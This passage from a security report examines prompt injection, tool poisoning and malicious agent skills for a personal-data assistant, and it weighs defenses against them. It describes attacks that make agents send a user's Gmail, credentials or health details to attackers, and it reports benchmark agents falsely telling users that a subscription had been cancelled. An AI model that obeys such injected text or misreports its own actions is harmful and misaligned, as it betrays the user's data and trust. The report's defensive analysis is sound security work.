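The Comet audit is closer to the example of the monitor, because it concerned the theft of private records through a web page. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test the browser before launch. In April 2025 the testers built several attacks in which the user asks for a summary of a page and the assistant sends the contents of the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server. The user had not opened or mentioned the mail, but the assistant could reach it because the browser was logged in.

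One of these attacks worked only because its text contained spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent. Designers can't easily predict when a defence that depends on such details will work, and testing one version of an attack reveals little about the next. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and Perplexity's head of security says that the company closed the gaps before launch. The audit therefore shows what was possible in an unfinished product but doesn't measure the risk to Comet's users today.

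### Willison's three conditions

Willison describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker needs all three, because the untrusted content carries instructions to the model and the outside communication carries the private data back.

The woman's assistant has all three because its task requires it to read her health note, read strangers' reviews and send an order. The channel for sending data out is the hardest of the three to recognise, because it need not look like a message. A request to load an image can carry data to the image's owner, and so can a link that the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen attacks on products from companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and reports that the vendors usually fixed them by blocking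 this channel.

Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes two cases from 2026 that test this condition. In one, researchers at Brave, a browser maker, asked Tabstack, Mozilla's cloud service through which AI agents use the web, to summarise a page. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors led the agent to open a form on the attacker's site, fill it in with the whole conversation and submit it. The agent had all three capabilities, and the attack succeeded. Mozilla confirmed the flaw within a day and confirmed a fix on 1 June.

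The other product, Cotypist, suggests the next words as a person types on a Mac. Its model runs on the device and the software can't take actions, so it has no way to send anything out, although it has access to private data and untrusted content. When Brave's researchers put instructions into a local document, the model began to suggest wrong words and the user's login details. No data left the computer, as Willison's condition predicts. But a user might accept such a suggestion while writing an email and send the login details to someone else.

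The condition covers only data theft. Untrusted content can make an assistant open a window in someone's home if the assistant has the power to act, even without private records or a channel back to the attacker. Bad advice requires only untrusted content, which was enough to corrupt the suggestions in the Cotypist case. Removing one of Willison's three capabilities protects the confidentiality of the woman's records, but a hostile review could still make her assistant order the wrong monitor.

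Brave concludes that a local model that reads untrusted content is structurally as exposed as one in the cloud. The argument is sound, because both receive instructions and data in one input. But the two cases don't establish that the risks are equally large, because the products differ in much more than where the model runs, and Brave reports only one demonstration of each, with no success rates. Brave also competes with Mozilla for users, although Mozilla and Cotypist's makers both confirmed the findings.

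### Text that outlasts the session

Many assistants keep a long-term memory, a set of notes about the user that the program adds to the model's input in later sessions. If an injection causes the model to save a note, the attacker's text will return whenever the program loads the memory. The note remains even if the woman closed the web page weeks ago and the shop has deleted the review. The model may also treat it as more reliable, because it now appears among the user's own preferences.

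Suppose that in March, while looking for running shoes, the assistant read a hostile page that made it save a note saying the woman prefers a certain brand of health devices. In autumn she asks for a blood-pressure monitor. The assistant opens only honest pages that day, but still favours the brand because of the note. Someone who investigates the purchase by checking that day's pages will find nothing wrong with them.

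Nassi and colleagues call this long-term memory poisoning, in which an ordinary injection writes to the "Saved Info" of Google's assistant. They did not demonstrate it themselves because another researcher had already done so on the Gemini web app. HiddenLayer showed the same effect on OpenClaw with a different method, using a script that planted instructions for later sessions.

An assistant without a memory feature is only partly safe from this, because the mailbox and calendar also keep what strangers send. An invitation to a weekly event stays in the calendar until someone deletes it, and the model reads the title each time the user asks about the week. Memory differs mainly in that the program may load it for every task, even those unrelated to the one in which the attack took place.

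### Harm to buyers and harm to sellers

Most tests of prompt injection record only whether the attacker succeeded. Wang, Li and colleagues, a different group from the one that tested OpenClaw, built StakeBench, a benchmark that also records who is harmed and whether the user's task still gets done. In a simulated online shop, they placed hostile instructions only in reviews, ratings and product descriptions, where a real reviewer or seller could put them.

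In the benchmark, attacks through the shop's content succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. The researchers ran each of the 264 test cases three times on each of four combinations, for 3,168 runs. The attack came through the shop's content in 1,872 of these and, for comparison, through the user's own request in the rest.

In this benchmark, averaged over the two agents, attacks on the user, such as extracting personal information or causing an unwanted purchase, succeeded about 50% of the time. They disrupted the requested task in only about 19% of runs, so checking that the order went through would often miss them. Attacks on sellers, such as false reviews or malicious cancellations, succeeded about 58% of the time and disrupted the task in about 37% of runs. These attacks matter to the user too, because an assistant that cancels an order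 or posts a false review under her name has broken the promise to do only what she asked.

The experiment most relevant to the woman's purchase varied how closely the attacker's aim resembled the user's. When the injection promoted a product of the kind the user wanted, it succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent and 79% with the other. For a product of a different kind, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. If these results carry over, a seller who wants the assistant to choose a different monitor has a much easier job than someone who wants it to buy a phone. (Sellers can also bias the choice with content that contains no instructions at all, which is a separate problem.)

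Wang and colleagues also found that agents fell for the hostile text in 97.2% of runs when placed in front of it, against 70.8% when they started from the shop's home page, because some failed before reaching the text. They infer that a more capable agent could be more vulnerable, since it would reach the text more often. This holds only if resistance to hostile text stays the same, but resistance has changed. The tests used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

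### Success rates in 2026

The best models have become far more resistant to prompt injection. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, in The Decoder, reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers could make 15 attempts. They succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against its successor Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 2.0%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results for competing models from the same system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%.

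OpenAI has since reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). That would be a failure rate of just under 3%, but the result comes from OpenAI's own test, as reported by a minor news site, and isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's figures.

Gray Swan began publishing independent results for many models on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

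The weakest results matter to anyone who plans to keep the model on the user's own device. Such a designer needs an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download and run, and iAfrica reports that these are generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Moving the model from the cloud to the laptop keeps the woman's health note away from the provider but may make the assistant easier for a reviewer to manipulate. (The tracker's open models are not necessarily ones that would fit on a laptop. Brave expects smaller local models to be worse at recognising malicious instructions.)

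Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An assistant that shops on ordinary websites is closer to the second setting, so its designer should look for the browser and computer-use figures in a system card and ignore the others.

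Gray Swan's attacks come largely from public contests in which people compete to manipulate models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and two government institutes, report on one large contest of this kind. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for a new round aimed at agents. Contests bring in more varied attacks than a developer's own staff would invent. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they do not end up in training data.

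A low score applies only to the attacks in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. It covered a mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which an automatic check replaces the user's approval. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically for this product and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts. His sample was small, and results for a programming agent may not carry over to a shopping assistant, but even a few successes show that the true rate is not zero.

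The same caution applies to Opus 5's browser result, for which The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence, and they are not a random sample, because attackers choose what they try.

Other products remained vulnerable that summer. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a web page could make xAI's Grok send out users' chats and personal information. xAI had known about the attack since June, but it still worked in August. A similar attack that month made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

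### How much hostile text is there?

The risk to an assistant depends on how many attacks it meets as well as how often each one succeeds. In April 2026, Google published the best evidence on how common attacks are. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. They looked for phrases typical of attacks, had Gemini classify the matches, and checked the results by hand.

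Google's researchers found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to keep AI agents away, and instructions to promote one business over others. An assistant shopping for a monitor would be most likely to encounter the last kind. Few pages attempted to steal data, and those that did were crude. The researchers did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that security experts had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from very few cases to slightly more.

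The study probably undercounts injections because its archive leaves out most social media, everything behind a login, and private mail and calendars. A search for familiar phrases will also miss a skilful injection that avoids them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security firm, published evidence of real attacks in the same week. For now, someone who browses ordinary websites probably meets few serious attacks, but someone with a determined enemy may receive many by email.

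### A hundred hostile items

If each hostile item independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ items succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.01$, this chance first exceeds 50% at 69 items and reaches about 63% at 100.

A 1% attack success rate is realistic. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that improved safeguards in its browser extension had cut the success rate of an adaptive attacker, one that tries and combines many techniques, from 8.0% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate in such tests as still a meaningful risk.

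The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. Published results for repeated attempts can be used to check it. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
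| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are all lower than independence predicts, and the gap is large for long series, probably because some test scenarios fall to almost any attempt while others withstand nearly all. Attacks also resemble one another. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of successful attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times. In the extreme case, where a hundred items are copies and the model treats every copy alike, the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. The woman's risk from a hundred hostile items would lie between 1% and 63%.

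This is better news for her than for the company that makes her assistant. If copies of one text tend to succeed or fail together, a text that works on her assistant will probably work on everyone else's too. In an invented example, each user's assistant reads 50 pages a day, one page in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of hostile pages succeed. Each user then has slightly less than a 2% chance of a successful attack in a year, but a company with a million users should expect about 18,000 successes. Correlation makes years with few successes more common and bad years much worse, without changing that average.

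This arithmetic is why Willison calls a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failing grade. If the model obeys one in five of the injections that get past such a filter, 1% of attacks succeed, and the calculation above applies. That figure assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, but an attacker who has rehearsed will choose a text that gets past both. A stricter filter would also flag more harmless text. Google's researchers found that most of their initial matches were harmless, many of them articles about prompt injection, and they needed people to make the final decision. A personal assistant has to decide in seconds, and a filter that removes everything resembling an instruction would also remove the clinic's request.

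More training examples are not a dependable remedy either. Zorz reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

Defenders reply that success rates have fallen so far that these calculations exaggerate the danger. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic describing Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Anthropic reports in its system card that resistance to injection improved more than any other part of its safety tests for agents. If the success rate per item fell from 1% to 0.01%, a hundred hostile items would have about a 1% chance of producing at least one success, even if the attempts were independent. Low rates also discourage attackers who post the same text everywhere and hope for a few victims, since they would earn less for the same effort.

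This reply is strong when the attacker is careless or the target is random. It is weaker against someone who studies one product, as Rehberger did, because the average success rate across a set of test attacks does not limit how well the best attack can do. Schneier thinks that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

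A resistant model is worth paying for in the woman's assistant because it will mean fewer leaks and wrong orders. But the designer still needs to enforce limits outside the model on what it can do if it is deceived.

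## What can a dishonest tool do that a web page cannot?

The woman's assistant orders the monitor through the shop's tool endpoint. The operator of such an endpoint can read everything the assistant puts into a call, writes the tool's description and its answers, and controls the software behind it. Anyone who breaks into the operator's server gains the same powers. Some of these adversaries want passwords or money, while others want a commission on whatever the assistant recommends or more customer data than an order requires.

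An attacker who posts a hostile review on a web page needs the assistant to open that page, and then has to trick the model into sending data somewhere. A tool's operator can skip both steps, because the assistant contacts the tool and sends it data as part of its normal work.

### How a tool reaches the model

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools. The application runs a client, which keeps a connection to each server, a program that offers one or more tools. When the client connects, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the arguments (the details a call must contain). The client puts all of this into the model's input. When the model chooses a tool, it fills in the arguments, the client sends them to the server, and the server's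 answer is also added to the model's input. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, report that one marketplace listed more than 18,000 servers within about a year. The protocol's specification does not require clients to check the descriptions they receive.

This arrangement gives a tool's operator several advantages over a web page's author. The model reads the tool's description before the user has asked for anything, and may read it again in tasks that have nothing to do with the tool. The arguments carry the user's data to the operator, so the tool meets Willison's third condition, a way to communicate with the outside, from the start. The model usually has to take the tool's answer as fact because it has no other way to check, for example, whether a parcel has shipped. The operator can also change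 the tool after the user has approved it.

Skills, an agent's installable add-ons, can be even more dangerous. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, explains that OpenClaw's skills have broad access to the local system and can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

### Instructions hidden in the description

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description or output. Suppose the woman added a parcel-tracking tool last winter, and its description includes an instruction to register every purchase with the tracker, along with the reason for it. When she asks for a blood-pressure monitor, that instruction is already in the model's input, even though there is no parcel to track yet. If the model follows the instruction, the tracker's operator receives her appointment and arm measurement. A log would record only a call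 to a tool she had approved.

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested this kind of attack on seven applications, most of them for programmers. They connected each application to a malicious server running on their own machines. One tool supposedly added two numbers, but its description directed the model to read files containing credentials and pass their contents in an extra argument. Another was described as having priority over all other tools, so that it could record what the user requested and which tools the assistant used. A third was meant to show the user a misleading link, and a fourth to make the assistant download and run a script.

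Five of the 28 combinations of application and attack succeeded fully, 7 succeeded partly, and 16 failed. Four of the five full successes were against Cursor, a programming editor. When a user asked Cursor to add 12 and 12, it read the credential files and sent their contents to the server without a warning. The script results are less alarming than they look, because the two applications that ran the script, Cursor and Cline, were explicitly instructed to.

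Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their test can't establish this, because Cursor ran on its default models while most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Cursor's failures may have been due to either the editor or the model. They report that three applications withstood the file attack because the model refused. There is some evidence that the application matters too, since Claude Code, with the same model, only partly blocked that attack.

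None of the seven applications systematically checked tool descriptions before accepting them, and five did not check them at all. User approval did not make up for this. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read a long one, so they could easily miss stolen text at the far end.

Both the applications and the models have changed since then. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, which tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases built around 45 real servers. Attacks succeeded in up to 72.8% of cases, and every model refused fewer than 3%. Those models date from 2025 or before, and the best models of 2026 resist injected text far better. But resistance to instructions on web pages may not carry over fully to tool descriptions, because a description is supposed to direct the model, with instructions such as "Always include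 the delivery postcode."

Huang and colleagues also list 57 threats to the protocol and its surroundings, and score each out of 50 for damage, ease of repetition, ease of attack, number of users affected and ease of discovery. Tool poisoning scores 46.5, while a tool that turns hostile after approval scores 34.5. Part of the gap comes from the damage scale, which gives 5 points for disclosing information and 10 for destroying a system. For a personal-data assistant, disclosure should score higher than destruction, because the woman can reinstall her software but cannot make her diagnosis private again. The researchers acknowledge that their scores are subjective, so a designer should use the list to look for missing threats without relying on the ranking.

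### Requests for more data than the task needs

An operator can often get private data without hiding anything. The shop's endpoint might list "date of birth" and "reason for purchase" among its arguments and mark both as recommended. The assistant has this information and is trying to complete the order, so it fills in both fields.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Liu built 192 situations in which an agent has to book or buy something, and ran each one unchanged and in nine variants that each change one thing. The agent received the user's preferences and 12 personal details, including a health condition. It was told to share only what the service needed and to ask before sharing two particular details. One program played the platform, another played the user, and fixed rules scored the results. Liu rebuilt the benchmark from scratch after its first release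 in July 2026, and the new results replace the old ones.

An agent succeeded only if it placed the right order, kept unnecessary details private, respected the consent rules, stayed within its spending authority and reported truthfully. Success rates across 17 open-weight models ranged from 2% to 82%. The tasks were possible, since a simple rule-based program achieved 100% without asking any unnecessary questions.

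| Change to the platform | What the agent did | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "recommended" fields added to the form | Sent a detail the service did not need | 2.4% | 58% |
| Same two fields | Sent a sensitive detail, such as a health condition | 1.9% | 24% |
| A review asking for two personal details | Sent at least one of them to the provider | 0.7% | 41% |
| A costlier option moved to the top and labelled as sponsored | Booked that option | 11% | 12% |
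| A countdown and scarcity banner on that option | Booked that option | 11% | 14% |

The two extra fields reduced overall success by 14 percentage points, more than any other change. The review result is for the planted review combined with the dishonest shop, discussed earlier, which worked in about two out of five attempts. Even without pressure, agents occasionally volunteered the user's health condition, usually in the form's free-text notes, in 45 of 2,567 runs, or just under 2%. At that rate, an assistant that places an order every week would make this mistake about once a year.

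The most common breach was submitting a detail without asking when the user had told the agent to ask first. The agent did this in 22% of runs on the unchanged platform, and a scripted agent that never asks did it in 38%. The service nearly always needed the detail, so the user might have agreed if asked. Even so, a user who wants to decide each time whether a shop gets her phone number has lost that choice, and she may not find out.

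Liu concludes that platforms' data requests and users' consent rules matter more than the ranking of options. There is good evidence that the requests and rules matter, because the paired runs differed only in the form. The comparison with ranking depends more on the set-up. Liu's user had told the agent to take the cheapest option that met her requirements, and the agent could see all six prices, so a sponsored label could do little to influence the choice. The woman, by contrast, has only asked for a monitor that suits her. Liu acknowledges that the relative sizes of the effects depend on how strong each change was, and that CAVEAT, a similar benchmark, found much larger effects from such sales cues.

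The tests also covered only open-weight models, with extended reasoning off or set low, so they don't measure the best closed models. The results are still relevant to a designer who wants to run the model on the user's own device. Within model families, smaller models tended to do worse. For example, the smallest Gemma 4 model succeeded in 10% of runs and the largest in 82%.

### The greedy operator who breaks no rule

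A malicious operator lies about what the tool does, while a greedy one labels the field "date of birth", explains in a privacy policy that the shop uses it for marketing, and may be acting lawfully. The woman loses the same information either way, but the greedy operator calls for a different defence, because a scanner has nothing to detect in an honest form and a model that fills it in has not obeyed any hidden instruction. Designers therefore have to decide which data each task needs and make the assistant withhold the rest.

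Liu tried this with a filter that removed optional fields, reviews and promotional labels before the model saw them. The share of runs in which the agent sent unnecessary details fell from 8.8% to 0.3% on one model and from 9.9% to 2.9% on another. Overall success rose by only 5 and 4 points, because most failures had other causes, including skipped consent questions. A real shop could get around the filter by marking the extra fields as required. The assistant would then have to ask the woman, find another shop, or give up on the order.

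Platforms can profit from an agent's compliance in other ways. Suppose the monitor comes with a trial subscription to an app, and the woman later tells her assistant to cancel it. Liu ran cancellations in which the platform offered a discount or a pause instead. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 runs. Without that instruction, agents accepted one in 168 of 1,343 runs, and three of the 17 models accounted for almost all of these. In 184 of 440 obstructed runs that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user it had cancelled the subscription. The platform had not lied to anyone in these runs, but it would have kept charging the user.

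Withholding optional details doesn't stop an operator from learning about the user. Huang and colleagues cite research on servers that infer private information from the pattern of calls alone. For example, a pharmacy whose tool receives a request for a large blood pressure cuff one week and for low-salt recipes the next can guess that the user has high blood pressure.

### False answers

The shop's endpoint could report that a monitor has passed clinical validation when it hasn't, or that a cuff fits a 36 cm arm when it only fits arms up to 32 cm. Such an answer contains no instruction, so it isn't prompt injection, and a model that resists injection perfectly would still treat it as true. The assistant can check the validation claim against an independent list, but not stock or delivery dates, which only the shop knows. If the shop promises delivery by the 12th but has no monitors in stock,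 the woman will find out when no parcel arrives.

An operator can also put instructions in a tool's answer. Wang and colleagues tested this in their benchmark of OpenClaw, using 131 skills from its public registry that could do damage if misused, including 22 that sent messages, 20 that exported data and 18 that handled money. Each test began with a harmless request, and the tool's answer contained an instruction to call one of the dangerous skills. The attack counted as successful if OpenClaw then called that skill.

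The simplest version of the attack succeeded in 34% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, and a version that combined several techniques succeeded in 53% to 67%. Marking the boundaries of outside text cut the combined version's success rate by about half. The best defence tested, which surrounds the prompt with protective text, reduced it to between 17% and 22%. OpenClaw called a tool in at least 93.8% of cases regardless of the attack or defence, so a user would probably have seen an agent that seemed to be working.

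These rates are out of date as estimates of today's risk. All three models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini) came out in 2024, and one is small enough to run on a laptop. Wang and colleagues also don't give the number of runs behind each rate, so small differences between the rates mean little. Wording alone left a sizeable share of attacks working on every model, and that result is likely to last.

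The benchmark also covers the agent's memory, with 40 cases for each type of attack. Attackers changed an entry in long-term memory in 60% to 72% of cases without a defence, and in 17% to 20% with the best defence. In these tests the attacker's text arrived through the user's own input, which a tool's operator doesn't control, so the figures aren't success rates for dishonest tools. They are still a reason to be careful about what an assistant saves after a tool call. If the woman's assistant records the shop's false claim about the cuff as a fact about her equipment, she may get the wrong size again next year.

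### Tools that change after approval

The first malicious protocol server that researchers found in real use was postmark-mcp, a package that let assistants send mail through the Postmark service. A developer published it in September 2025, and the security firm Koi found that he had taken the code from Postmark's official project. The first fifteen versions worked as promised, but the sixteenth added a line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address.

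The assistant wrote an ordinary email and called an ordinary-looking tool, which delivered the message and reported success. The tool's code added the extra recipient, and that code was never part of the model's input. Because the attack didn't depend on deceiving the model, better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the hostile version on 17 September. These dates don't support Koi's description of the case as a warning about tools that work properly for months and then become malicious. Koi also writes of 1,500 downloads a week, whereas The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked every day rests on guesses about how many downloads were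 in use and how much mail each user sent, but the theft itself is not in doubt. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

An operator can also change a tool without releasing a new version. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that attackers were distributing through public proposals to change other people's software projects. The server offered tools to format and summarise text. After an application had called them three times, the server began returning different tool descriptions, which directed the agent to look for passwords and other credentials. A user who tried the tools once or twice before approving them would have seen only the harmless descriptions.

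In a third case, Unit 42 analysed a skill that targeted the agent's advice. The skill, money-radar, claimed to compare banks, brokers and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to use the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time by editing the list, without changing the installed skill.

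A tool like this for health devices could recommend whichever monitor paid best that week. The woman would receive the recommendation as the considered judgement of her own assistant, which makes it more persuasive than an advertisement. (Sellers can also influence the choice through what they claim in a tool catalogue, without any control over the assistant.)

### What researchers found in public marketplaces

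Most of the recorded cases come from marketplaces for skills, mainly ClawHub, where OpenClaw's users share them. Koi (2026) examined every skill on ClawHub early in the year and judged 341 malicious. Among the larger studies that followed, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious skills by observing their behaviour, while *MalSkills* (2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) ran automatic detectors over several marketplaces and checked flagged skills by hand.

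| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.3% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 that hid their purpose | 0.06% |

The shares differ by a factor of about 200, and a few busy attackers explain much of the difference. A single campaign produced 335 of the 341 malicious skills found in Koi's first audit. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, one actor accounted for 54.1% of the observed activity. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns. Attackers also publish the same skill many times under different names, and *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed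 76 malicious skills in an old snapshot of ClawHub, counted each copy separately. The low figures are probably underestimates, because researchers could confirm only skills that their detectors had flagged, and in some studies only some of those.

A user's risk depends on which skills people install, which a count of uploads doesn't measure. A hundred copies of a fake cryptocurrency tool matter less to someone with a personal-data assistant than one popular, dishonest calendar skill. Most of the skills in Koi's audit were aimed at people who trade cryptocurrency or use video tools, but 17 claimed to connect an agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services, and someone setting up a personal-data assistant would search for skills like these.

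In the typical attack, the skill's documentation had instructions to first install a helper program, which stole passwords, browser data and files. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of these cases are familiar software attacks in a new setting. But because a skill runs while the agent is working on a user's task, its author can present reading passwords as "authentication setup" and collecting files as part of the task. One skill in the collection made every later session of the agent fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

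Most threat models exclude an adversary who controls the user's device, and a thief whose program runs with the user's privileges comes close to that. But if the program got there through a skill that the assistant installed, the designer made that possible. The designer can reasonably promise no protection after such a takeover, but the exclusion doesn't justify letting skills install programs.

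### Would review and signing be enough?

Phone users already rely on app stores to review software and check its signatures, and there is evidence that the same remedy could work here. The platforms removed all 157 malicious skills identified in *Do Not Mention This to the User* after the researchers reported them. Regular review also looks manageable for a marketplace with paid staff. The detector in *MalSkills* flagged 620 of some 150,000 skills, and two researchers checked all 620 by hand and confirmed 400.

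Signing would have helped in some of the cases above. A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. If Postmark had signed its server and assistants had required that signature, the copied package would have failed the check. Huang and colleagues propose signed tool definitions that an operator can't change without registering the tool again. An application that compared each new description with the approved one would have detected the switch that Fogel describes. Huang and colleagues did not test either proposal, and asking the user to approve a tool again helps only if the user reads the request.

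But review misses a good deal. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three marketplaces that claimed to have security checks. Between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had introduced two scanners, Unit 42 found five malicious skills there that the scanners had not blocked. One publisher had added 22 MB of filler to a file to exceed many scanners' size limits. Another firm had publicly exposed that skill in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such skills, including Koi's product, so Unit 42's and Koi's reports aren't independent of each other. OpenClaw nonetheless deleted all five skills and banned the accounts that Unit 42 had named.

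Stricter scanning could close some of these gaps, such as the one for large files, but not the one money-radar used, because a publisher can change what a tool delivers after it has been reviewed. A signature on the skill would have remained valid throughout. The same applies to any tool that runs on the operator's own server, where neither the user nor the marketplace can inspect the code that handles a call. The shop can start selling the orders to a data broker without changing its signed description.

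Review is still useful because it removes the crudest attacks and makes impersonation harder. Designers should use it to decide which tools to offer, but continue to treat the operator of every approved tool as an adversary who will keep all the data the tool receives. When the assistant orders the monitor, it should leave out the reason for the purchase, even if the shop's form has a field for it.

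## Which protections hold once the model has been deceived?

Suppose a hostile review has deceived the model, and the model will now do whatever the review's author wants. Any protection the designer can still guarantee depends on the ordinary software around the model or on the woman herself.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this requirement. Their six design patterns come closer to meeting it by limiting the tasks an agent can do.

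*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compared nine defences and found that marking outside text, or repeating the user's request after it, needed less computation but added negligible security. Defences that check the agent's tool calls could intercept attacks that broke their rules, but needed up to three times the computation.

### Fixing the plan first

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model sees the user's request and the available tools, and writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything a stranger wrote. Ordinary software then lets the assistant make only those calls. For "send today's schedule to my boss", the list contains one call that reads the calendar and one that sends an email to the boss's address. A hostile invitation in the calendar can't add a call that opens a window or emails somebody else. It can still change the text of the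 email, because that text comes from the calendar.

This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an idea of how much it protects, using the banking part of AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. The banking part pairs 16 tasks with nine attacks each. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack requires a tool call or file that the honest task would never involve, so a fixed plan generally defeats it. In the other 47, the plan may already contain everything the attacker needs, such as a payment when the task is to pay a bill.

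A plan can also be too loose to guarantee anything. In one banking task, the agent has to follow the instructions in a file. In two runs, the model planned for this by writing a program with a branch for every tool that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and the attack succeeded.

An assistant that plans first cannot complete tasks on its own when the next step depends on what it finds. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email from Bob that recommends a place to stay but links to a separate document for the booking details. A plan written before the assistant opened the email may not include permission to open that document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to matter little for email and calendar assistants, since a stranger's text should rarely determine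 which actions these assistants take. The woman's assistant can plan to find a deadline in the clinic's mail, but if the clinic had put its instructions behind a link, the assistant would have to stop and ask her.

### Keeping the model that reads away from the tools

Willison proposed in 2023 that an agent should divide its work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts a delivery date from a web page, ordinary software stores the date under a name. The privileged model can then direct that software to put the named value into the calendar without receiving the value itself. If hostile text deceives the quarantined model, the date may be wrong, but the text can't make that model call a tool.

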